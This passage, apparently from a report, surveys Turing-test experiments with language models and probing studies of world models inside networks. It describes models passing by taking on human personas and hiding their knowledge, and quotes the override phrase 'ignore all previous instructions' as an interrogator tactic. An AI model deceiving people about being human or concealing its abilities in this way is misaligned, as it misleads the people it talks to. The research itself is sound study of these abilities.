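| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA was there to check whether the interrogators were just guessing. If they all had been, ELIZA would have won about half of its games too. Many of those who picked it as the human did so because it didn't fit their idea of an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

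A third experiment, with 205 people recruited through Prolific, tested whether five minutes was too short. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%. ELIZA won 17%.

GPT-5's result isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.5's, but Llama and ELIZA played both short and long games. Among online participants, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could easily be due to chance. Together they suggest that extra time helps interrogators somewhat, though not enough to catch Llama within 15 minutes.

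### What "not below chance" means

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. The rule depends on how often the machine would win so few games if the interrogators were guessing. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the interrogators can probably tell the machine from a human, and it fails. Llama with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against students. Guessing would produce 49 wins or fewer about 19% of the time, so Llama passed.

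This rule makes a small experiment easier to pass. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, a language model posing as someone's friend won seven of 20 games against the real friend. If the interrogators had been guessing, the model would have won seven or fewer about 13% of the time, so it would pass, even though they chose the real friend almost twice as often. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt also passed among online participants, winning 32 of 76 games (42%), but failed among students.

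Llama won 49 of its 108 games with the students, which is consistent with a true win rate from about 36% to 55% (95% confidence interval). The students could therefore have been identifying the human as much as 64% of the time, so Llama's pass with them is weak evidence that they couldn't tell Llama from a human.

The 15-minute results are much stronger. By the same calculation, Llama's true win rate was between 48% and 64%, and GPT-5's between 51% and 67%. Interrogators were therefore probably right no more than 52% of the time against Llama and 49% against GPT-5. These ranges are slightly too narrow, because the calculation assumes that games were independent, but each interrogator played more than one.

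GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so strictly speaking it wasn't indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that real people would also differ in how often interrogators chose them. If people played only against other people, the average win rate would be 50%, but someone with the right personality might win 73% of the time. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old.

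This reply is good if the question is whether a machine can pass for some person, but it doesn't show that the machine talks like people in general. The result suggests that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, and that GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than most humans did.

### How much the persona matters

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Both versions used the same model, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, so the difference came from how the model presented itself. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group alone, although combining the groups suggests that it did somewhat better.

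The model also mattered, since GPT-4.5 did much better than Llama with the same persona. GPT-4.5 may have followed the conversation more intelligently, or it may just have been better at slang. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since either ability would make a witness more convincing.

Jones and Bergen don't think that the persona undermines the pass. They argue that all programs need instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no special prompt. They also argue that superficial tricks can't be enough in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. But if interrogators judge by style, a machine can beat real people just by matching the style they expect from a human.

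The basic prompt described the game, but the models didn't work out how to play it well. According to UC San Diego, Bergen concludes that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. A later experiment in Finland weakens this conclusion. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their planned Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt for the machine.

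In its prompt, ChatGPT described an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. It warned against lists, balanced arguments and "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". The researchers added only a limit on the length of each answer, and the model passed with this prompt. So at least one newer model can work out how to seem human if asked to do so as a separate step. Its solution also relied mostly on manner, and included hiding some of its ability.

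### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen classified the games by what the interrogators did. The categories overlap, because many interrogators tried several approaches.

| What the interrogator did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
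| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning | 12% |

The reasons for their verdicts followed a similar pattern, most often concerning how a witness wrote (27%), such as a typo, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Interrogators cited knowledge and reasoning much less often, and many could only say that one witness felt right. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, which reports the team's earlier two-party tests, also found that style and social cues mattered more than traditional notions of intelligence.

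Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried to override the machine's prompt with a command like "ignore all previous instructions". But few tried either approach, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful for telling machines from people. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so a language model has plenty of text to draw on. Robert French expected questions about bodily experience to expose machines. His own questions were about experiences that hardly anyone had written about, so this result doesn't refute him.

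Interrogators also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. A hard question can therefore still expose a language model, often because the model answers too well. To pass as human, a modern model has to hide how much it knows about almost every subject, not just its skill at arithmetic.

### Whether free questioning is a severe test

Daniel Dennett and Stuart Shieber both relied on the interrogator's freedom to ask unexpected questions. Interrogators in the San Diego experiments could ask almost anything, but a typical five-minute conversation had only eight messages. The interrogator sent each witness about four, and most interrogators used some of them for small talk. The 15-minute games allowed about 11.

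Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, so the results depended little on such questions. By a rough calculation, a machine that lost all of those games but otherwise did as well as GPT-4.5 with the persona would still win about 64% of the time (0.88 × 73%), enough to pass comfortably.

GPT-4.5's results on other tests show that it is not such a machine, but the win rate alone can't distinguish it from one. The freedom to ask hard questions makes the test severe only if interrogators use it, so these passes are much weaker evidence of general intelligence than Dennett had in mind.

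These results are still evidence of conversational ability. Small talk was enough to expose ELIZA in about three-quarters of its games, because a witness has to follow the conversation, remember what it has said and respond to jokes. A machine that can do this for 15 minutes has abilities that no chatbot had when Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges.

### A Finnish test and an outdated clue

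Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail their test in Finnish, because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from formal written Finnish. Each of the 36 participants was a judge and a human witness at the same time. A judge wrote a question, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT, and chose between them. The judge repeated this at least twice before giving a final verdict.

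The final verdicts were right in 17 games (47%) and wrong in 16 (44%), and the judge was undecided in the other three. This met the researchers' standard for a pass, but with so few games, judges who were right about two-thirds of the time could have produced the same result. Although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, judges asked only about five questions on average, hardly more than in a five-minute game in San Diego.

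The limit on length also helped the model, because length can be a useful clue and the model had to match the length of the human's answer. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put people and small, freely available language models in three-minute group chats. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average, while the models wrote more than three times as many and made about half as many spelling mistakes. The 17 people identified who was human with 72% accuracy.

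The Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign that an answer came from a person, and it misled them. In the 23 rounds where a judge gave this reason, two judgements were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In earlier studies, where the impostors were people from outside a community, language had been the most reliable way to spot them. The judges wrongly assumed that a language model would have the same difficulty with language.

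### Speech, and pretending to be a friend

Machines have done much worse in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded short conversations between volunteers and nine systems that listen and talk. They mixed these with recordings of two people talking and of synthetic voices reading scripts. In an online game, 397 people listened to the recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was human. The listeners were right 73% of the time overall. They took the nine systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time, but recognised real people in 87% of the English recordings and 70% of the Chinese ones.

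Reviewers then rated the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems came close to people in logical coherence and in remembering what was said. They did badly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they agreed, apologised and thanked people too much. The listeners couldn't ask questions, which made this test easier for the machines than Turing's in one respect, but the machines still failed, mostly because of their manner. Manner was also the main reason for the successes in text. Li and colleagues collected these judgements by September 2025, so the results don't cover newer voice systems.

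Imitating a particular person is harder than imitating people in general. Wellyanto and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro access to about 434,000 messages from one researcher's private conversations, along with his autobiography and personality test results. The model played 20 games against the researcher himself and ten against friends who were pretending to be him. Interrogators chose the model in seven of the games against friends, but ten games are too few to show that it was the better impostor.

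The interrogators, who were also his friends, didn't know that an AI was playing, and only six of 20 said afterwards that they had suspected it. Some noticed that the model overused his favourite emojis. One recognised the real man when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been on a bachelor party. The model was in the same chat but missed the reference. The rules kept players to a set topic, to prevent questions such as what someone had received for a birthday, so the model didn't face the questions a suspicious friend would ask first.

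### Beyond conversation

*Nature Human Behaviour* published a much broader study in October 2026. An early version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), concluded that AI systems were not far from passing as people in both language and vision. According to Harvard, the 2026 version uses 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI models, and 72,191 short tests in which a judge had to tell the two apart. Three of the six tasks involve language: captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation. The other three involve naming the main colour in a scene, listing three objects in a picture, and producing a sequence of the points where someone viewing a picture would look.

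How well a system imitated people had little to do with its scores on standard measures of performance. One possible reason, suggested by the object task, is that imitating people requires knowing what they notice as well as what is there. A system may accurately list a hinge, a skirting board and a light switch but omit the dog that most people would mention. This finding supports the view that likeness to people is different from ability, although a judge who sees only a caption or a list of objects can't probe either very deeply.

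Simple AI judges told the two apart better than people did in this study, so human judges missed differences that a machine could find.

### What AI judges notice

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested AI judges on conversations from the San Diego experiments. For each of 557 games, they gave each judge two transcripts, one with the human witness and one with the machine. The interrogators in these games had been right 55% of the time. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 76% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, was right 89% of the time.

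Much of the language models' advantage disappeared when the witness had a persona.

| Judge | Right, witness without persona | Right, witness with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

The human result in the last column means that always choosing the opposite of the interrogator's verdict would have been right 60% of the time. When the witness had a persona, the best language models did no better than that. The models judge a conversation by its content and coherence, much as people do, and a well-chosen character can mislead them too.

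The persona made little difference to GPTZero's results. GPTZero measures how probable each word is according to a language model, and language models tend to produce more predictable text than people do, even when they play a character. This method detected language models but worked poorly on ELIZA, whose text comes from fixed rules. GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it as a machine every time.

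These results show that the machines' replies still differed from people's in ways the interrogators missed. An accuracy of 89% implies, by the accuracy bound for three-party tests, an average divergence from the human witnesses of at least 0.3 nats per conversation, so the machines were far from ideal predictors. But the difference GPTZero detects isn't evidence that the machines lacked intelligence, because a very intelligent writer could also choose predictable words.

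Comparing the AI judges with the human interrogators isn't entirely fair. The AI judges only read transcripts and had no five-minute limit, while the interrogators had to think of questions for two witnesses at once. The best AI judges were also newer than the machines they judged, and may have seen text from those machines in training.

### The demand for longer tests and expert judges

Whether machines have passed the Turing test depends on which version one means.

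| Version | Best result for a machine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 5 minutes, ordinary judges, persona | Won 73% of games | Passed |
| Text, 15 minutes, ordinary judges, persona | Won 59% of games | Passed |
| Text, 5 minutes, students as judges, basic prompt | Won 28% of games | Failed |
| Text in Finnish, about five questions | Judges right in 47% of games, wrong in 44% | Passed, but only 36 games |
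| Text, a known person against an imitation | Won 35% of games | Too few games to tell |
| Recorded speech | Passed for human in 31% of cases | Failed |
| Text, an hour or more, motivated experts | No result yet | Open |

Some critics think that only the last version counts, because short games with ordinary people mostly measure how careless the judges are. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing the San Diego results under the heading *Large language models pass the Turing test*, thought it was too early to say that AI had passed. The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor reflects a similar view in its rules, which include two-hour interviews.

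Jones and Bergen answer that they ran what most researchers regard as the standard test, with a lay interrogator and a five-minute limit, and that tripling the time didn't change the outcome. Interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, didn't do consistently better either. Jones and Bergen accept that longer games, recruited experts, rewards for correct answers or practice with feedback might still make a difference.

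Their evidence about knowledge is limited because it comes from ordinary participants who rated their own knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have tried to expose one. The interrogators also received no feedback after each round, so they could not learn which clues were misleading. A warning that language models can write slang might have helped many of the Finnish judges.

Other results suggest that judges with relevant experience could do better. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar, though age may explain part of the difference. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test with rock climbers. The model got the facts and slang of climbing right, but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges who share an unusual experience seem to ask better questions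 than judges who make small talk.

The experts' method would matter too. If they caught a machine by typing gibberish or running its replies through GPTZero, they would show that it can be distinguished from a person, but not that it is less intelligent. To test intelligence, they would have to pose unfamiliar problems, ask follow-up questions, and check whether the machine's answers were worse than the human witnesses' answers.

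An experiment would also need about 150 games to have an 80% chance of showing that experts who are right 60% of the time do better than guessing. A trial under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet includes only three interviews with the computer.

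## Whether trained predictors contain models of the world

Human judges see only a machine's replies, and prediction loss depends only on the probabilities it assigns. A shortcut can sometimes produce equally good replies or probabilities, so neither test shows whether the machine uses a model of the world. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained networks. Many study small networks that predict moves in a board game, turns in a street grid or the positions of planets, because in these cases they know exactly what a correct model would contain.

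### A working test for a world model

For the purposes of these experiments, a network contains a world model if it meets three conditions:

1. Researchers can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity.
2. Altering that activity changes the network's output as a change in the world would.
3. The network can use the same state to answer in new situations.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) defines a language model's world model by the first two conditions. The third rules out a state that helps with only one familiar task. As the paper's title indicates, a few worked examples can get a language model to use such a representation, so one failure on a new task doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

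Researchers check the first condition with a probe. A network processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Building a probe takes three steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs for which the true state of the world is known, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a small separate program, the probe, to work out the state from those numbers.
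3. Test the probe on inputs that it hasn't seen.

A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network, so it can do more of the computation needed to find the state, and its success is weaker evidence about the network under study.

Researchers check the second condition by intervening on the network. They pause it partway through its layers and change the activations until the probe reads a different state. They then run the remaining layers and compare the output with what would be correct in the altered world.

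A high probe score may mean little if the answer is easy to predict from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score of a simple program that uses only surface features of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible score. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time and the ceiling is 100%. If the floor is 50%, the probe has covered 80% of the distance from floor to ceiling, but if the floor is 88%, it has covered only about 17%.

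### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colour of each disc requires following all the changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each playable square was a token, and the network received no information that the tokens stood for squares, that C4 was next to C5, or that there was a board. After the model had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the team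 trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games it hadn't seen, that copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

The best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The probe's accuracy therefore depended partly on what the network had learned in training.

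The team then altered the activations to change one square, for example from white to black, in 1,000 positions. They compared the altered board's legal moves with the same number of the network's top predictions, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. The alteration reduced the average number of errors from 2.68, when the predictions still fitted the old board, to 0.12. The team repeated the experiment with 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned legal moves for those boards by storing positions from its training games.

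Linear probes misread more than 20% of the squares, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network, which predicts moves for both players, represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" therefore means black on one turn and white on the next, and a weighted sum can't switch between the two. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares was right about 75% of the time, but one for mine, yours and empty was right 99.6% of the time. The team could also change a disc's owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

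This result holds up against Garg's baseline, a program that records who placed each disc but never changes its colour. That program gets about 80% of the squares right. The linear black-and-white probe did worse, so its score was no evidence that the network had tracked the colour changes. The linear mine-and-yours probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

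Othello-GPT doesn't always seem to need its model of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared. Most squares are full by then, and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game. The network therefore probably has both a model of the board and a shortcut.

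### Taxi routes and an impossible map

Choosing legal moves is a weak test of whether a predictor models a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A move is legal unless the column is full. In more than 99% of positions every column is open, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would choose a legal move.

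Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. They trained networks on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of taxi rides, another from the shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random wanderings. After training, nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal.

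When two trips with the same destination reach the same intersection by different routes, a network should allow exactly the same turns from there on. The researchers then checked whether each network did this. In another test, they simulated detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, and counted how often the whole route was still valid.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Score for treating equivalent routes alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
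|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with imitation traffic | 31 million | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 91 million | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first two networks could hardly handle detours, although the probe results look reassuring for all three. Even when the researchers replaced only 1% of the turns, the first network's share of valid routes fell to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so roughly a third of the trips would have included at least one detour, and the network must have failed on most of those.

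The researchers also tried to reconstruct a street map from each network's routes. They added a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise fit, but the maps still contained streets that ran in impossible directions and needed flyovers over other streets. Occasional mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the third network made them, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

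The third network is the hardest to classify. Its map was impossible and it failed to treat equivalent routes alike about half the time, yet 97% of its routes were valid even when the researchers replaced half of the turns. A network with an incoherent model can evidently often navigate successfully, including in situations that disrupt a network trained only on the best routes.

GPT-4 had similarly mixed results on puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were allowed. It scored only 21% on this equivalent of the test with two routes to one intersection. Newer models may do better, but correct answers don't guarantee that a model has a consistent internal state.

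### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a gravitational force. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned an explanation like Newton's or only a description like Kepler's.

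They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then trained the network a little more on the forces acting on some planets and had it predict the forces on the others. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough.

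The network's answers were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted those answers in each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each sample, and one made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple comparison program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

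The researchers also ran a small version of the experiment on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without being told that the latter were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the experiment shows that they failed to recognise when it applies.

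*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and calculating a gravitational force requires accurate distances.

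Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors during training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. Given 100 past positions, the network represented the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). Given only the last two positions, it did the reverse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipses. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law, but too few to fit an ellipse.

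The network with the longer context also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of an error in any one. The lowest prediction error therefore accompanied Kepler's model, not Newton's. This evidence comes from probes, not interventions, but it suggests why training on orbits may never produce Newton's deeper law. If every planet in the data follows an ellipse around a single sun, prediction requires only a good model of ellipses. That is a real model of those orbits, but it would presumably be little use in a system with two suns.

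### What acting requires

The networks discussed so far make predictions but do not act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, which they define as the probability of each possible next state after each action.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent must handle goals with up to n steps, such as fetching a key, opening a door and then reaching an exit, as well as choices between such goals. If δ is its maximum failure rate, its chance of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

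The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes opens, and it has to choose between two goals. One is for the door to open on more than 60 of the next 100 pushes, and the other is for it to open on 60 or fewer. Each goal requires a different first action, so the robot's first action shows which goal it chose. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to reach. Repeating this with numbers other than 60 shows where its choice changes, which reveals roughly how often the door opens.

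If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and 0.02 if it can handle goals of 1,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked well even though the agent failed completely at some goals, as long as its average failure rate was low.

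Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next moment doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

Neither result applies directly to a system that only predicts text. Such a system doesn't choose actions to reach goals, so it has no choices from which to recover the probabilities. The result about immediate goals doesn't show that a system can predict the next token without a world model, because a predictor has to give accurate probabilities, not just pick the best option. The first theorem is more relevant to language models trained to carry out long tasks, such as finding and fixing software faults. If they succeed at a wide enough range of tasks in some environment, their choices must contain information about how that environment responds.

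The theorem also assumes that the agent can fully see its environment, but in conversation other people's thoughts are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully see. But the original theorem shows only that the model can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan, so it leaves open whether the second condition of the working test is met.

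### What language models represent about the people they talk to

Large language models learn from text about almost everything, so researchers can't write down the complete state of the world it describes, as they can for Othello, but they can still probe for particular facts. Garg reexamined several well-known results from such probes. Probes can read the coordinates of places around the world from Llama 2's activations much more accurately than a program can guess them from the spelling of the places' names. For places within New York City, however, the probes were about as accurate as the program, which could use clues in the names, such as boroughs.

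Probes for whether a statement is true gave stronger results. Those trained only on comparisons between numbers identified correct Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. A program that relied on the wording did no better than chance, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with translations.

In a dialogue, the most important part of the world to model is often the other person. To predict how someone will reply to "The match is off", it helps to know whether they had tickets and have already heard the news. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such a model of the user in the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was, for example, an older woman or a person with little schooling. Linear probes then predicted the user's age,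 gender, education and social class from the chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy.

These scores are much less impressive when compared with Garg's baseline. A program that counted short sequences of letters and words in the conversations was right 92% to 98% of the time, because the role-played users' wording revealed the answers. The probes may have relied on the same clues, so their accuracy doesn't establish whether the predictor contains a model of the user.

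Chen and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. They altered the activations in two opposite directions, such as towards high and low social class, and asked the chatbot the same question each time. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, the chatbot had listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers shifted the activations towards low social class, it answered that there were no direct flights. The alteration affected the answers, but it might have done so by making words about cheap travel more likely, without changing a separate representation of the user.

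Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, started from real conversations and from what the model itself inferred about the user, whether or not it was right. Their method works as follows:

1. Show a language model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user.
2. Compress its activations from the conversation into 128 numbers.
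3. Insert these numbers into a copy of the model that has seen only the questions.
4. Adjust the compression and the insertion until the copy gives the same answers as the original.

The copy isn't given the conversation, so the 128 numbers must carry all the information it needs to match the original's answers about the user. The researchers could then edit those numbers, for example to change the user's inferred gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed 78% of the answers to the intended ones, compared with 21% for a standard method of editing the activations and 13% for random changes. The advantage was smaller in the two other models they tested.

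The edits weren't very precise, since they also changed 37% of the answers about other traits. The method also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers had trained it on the same kind of multiple-choice questions. But the edits affected other behaviour too. Editing the user's traits could change which film a model recommended, and editing the user's apparent intentions could affect whether it refused the same request.

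They also found that probes that work well on artificial conversations can work badly on natural ones. Probes trained on prompts in which users stated their traits scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on what the models inferred from natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Detecting a trait that a user has stated seems to be a different task from inferring it from other things they say.

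These studies cover what kind of person the user is, but conversation also depends on what the user knows and believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examined beliefs in short stories where two characters each change something, such as what is in a cup, and may not see what the other has done. By altering activations, the researchers found that the language model attaches identifiers to the parts of the story and later uses them to look back and retrieve the right part. If one character can see the other, the model uses a further identifier to bring in what the observing character saw.

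This mechanism keeps a character's beliefs separate from the facts, and predicting what a person will say requires the same separation. But the stories are simple and state who saw what. A model talking to a real person has to infer from hints what that person knows, and may have to revise its conclusion several times during the conversation.

### When prediction produces a coherent model

The variety of the training data seems to matter a lot. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests with equivalent routes and detours to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games recognised when different openings led to the same board and played almost perfectly after detours, while the version trained on championship games usually didn't recognise this and failed at the first detour. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games include less of what the rules allow.

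The random games also far outnumbered the championship games, so this comparison can't separate variety from quantity. The taxi experiment helps a little, because the network with imitation traffic trained on more than ten times as many sensible routes as the first network but coped no better with detours.

A network also tends to learn only as much of the state as its predictions require. Two Othello boards can differ and still have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the board, some got squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves, so they had recovered "enough of" the board for the original task. Such a partial model can still help with new tasks. After further training, a network first trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

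Prediction is therefore most likely to produce a coherent model when the training data reach the same states in many different ways and what comes next depends on every part of the state. If what comes next depends on only some parts, a partial model is enough. For example, a predictor can get legal moves right without distinguishing between board positions that allow the same moves. Shortcuts are most likely when the data follow a few familiar paths, as the shortest taxi routes do.

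Human conversation shares features with both kinds of data. People talk for a purpose and repeat themselves, so much of what they say follows common patterns. But they also discuss the same places, objects and people from many angles, and return to details mentioned much earlier. A language model might therefore have a coherent model of who is in the room in a story, a partial one of what its user already knows, and only a shortcut for predicting the usual reply to "How was your weekend?"

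An interrogator can also use detours to tell these apart. After a witness explains how it would get home from a party, the interrogator can say, one at a time, that the last train left early, that the friend with the car has been drinking, and that the party was in another city. A witness that tracks the situation can revise its plan each time, while one that relies on familiar phrases is likely to contradict itself.

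## Whether better prediction means more general intelligence

The Othello and taxi experiments each examined one small world whose rules the researchers knew. Comparing whole language models requires a broader measure, such as prediction loss. Anyone with a model and some text it hasn't seen can calculate its loss, and the result doesn't depend on what an interrogator thinks to ask. If loss also tracked general ability closely, it could replace conversation as the test.

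### A straight line through 30 models

The best early evidence that better prediction means more general intelligence comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They considered the Turing test impractical because its result depends so heavily on the interrogator's subjective judgement, so they measured intelligence by average scores on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. They measured how well 30 publicly available models, with 1.3 billion to 72 billion weights, compressed text from the same three areas. The text was web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, roughly 100 million characters or more of each, and was recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

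Models divide text into tokens differently, so the team compared bits per character instead of bits per token. Suppose one model splits a 12-character phrase into three tokens at 2 bits each, and another splits it into two tokens at 3 bits each. The second has the higher loss per token, but both need 6 bits for the phrase, or 0.5 bits per character. The team also gave every model the same amount of preceding text, because a model that can use more of it has an advantage.

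Average benchmark scores fell almost on a straight line when plotted against bits per character. The correlation was −0.94, where −1 would be a perfect line, and scores were typically 2.8 percentage points off the line. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. The models came from different companies and had different designs and training data, so the pattern wasn't limited to one family of models.

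A line like this is more useful for telling a small model from one ten times its size than for ranking two similar ones. If each score is about 2.8 points off the line, the gap between two models will typically differ from the predicted gap by about 4 points. The correlation also doesn't show that better prediction causes the higher scores, since a company that trains for longer on better data will probably improve both.

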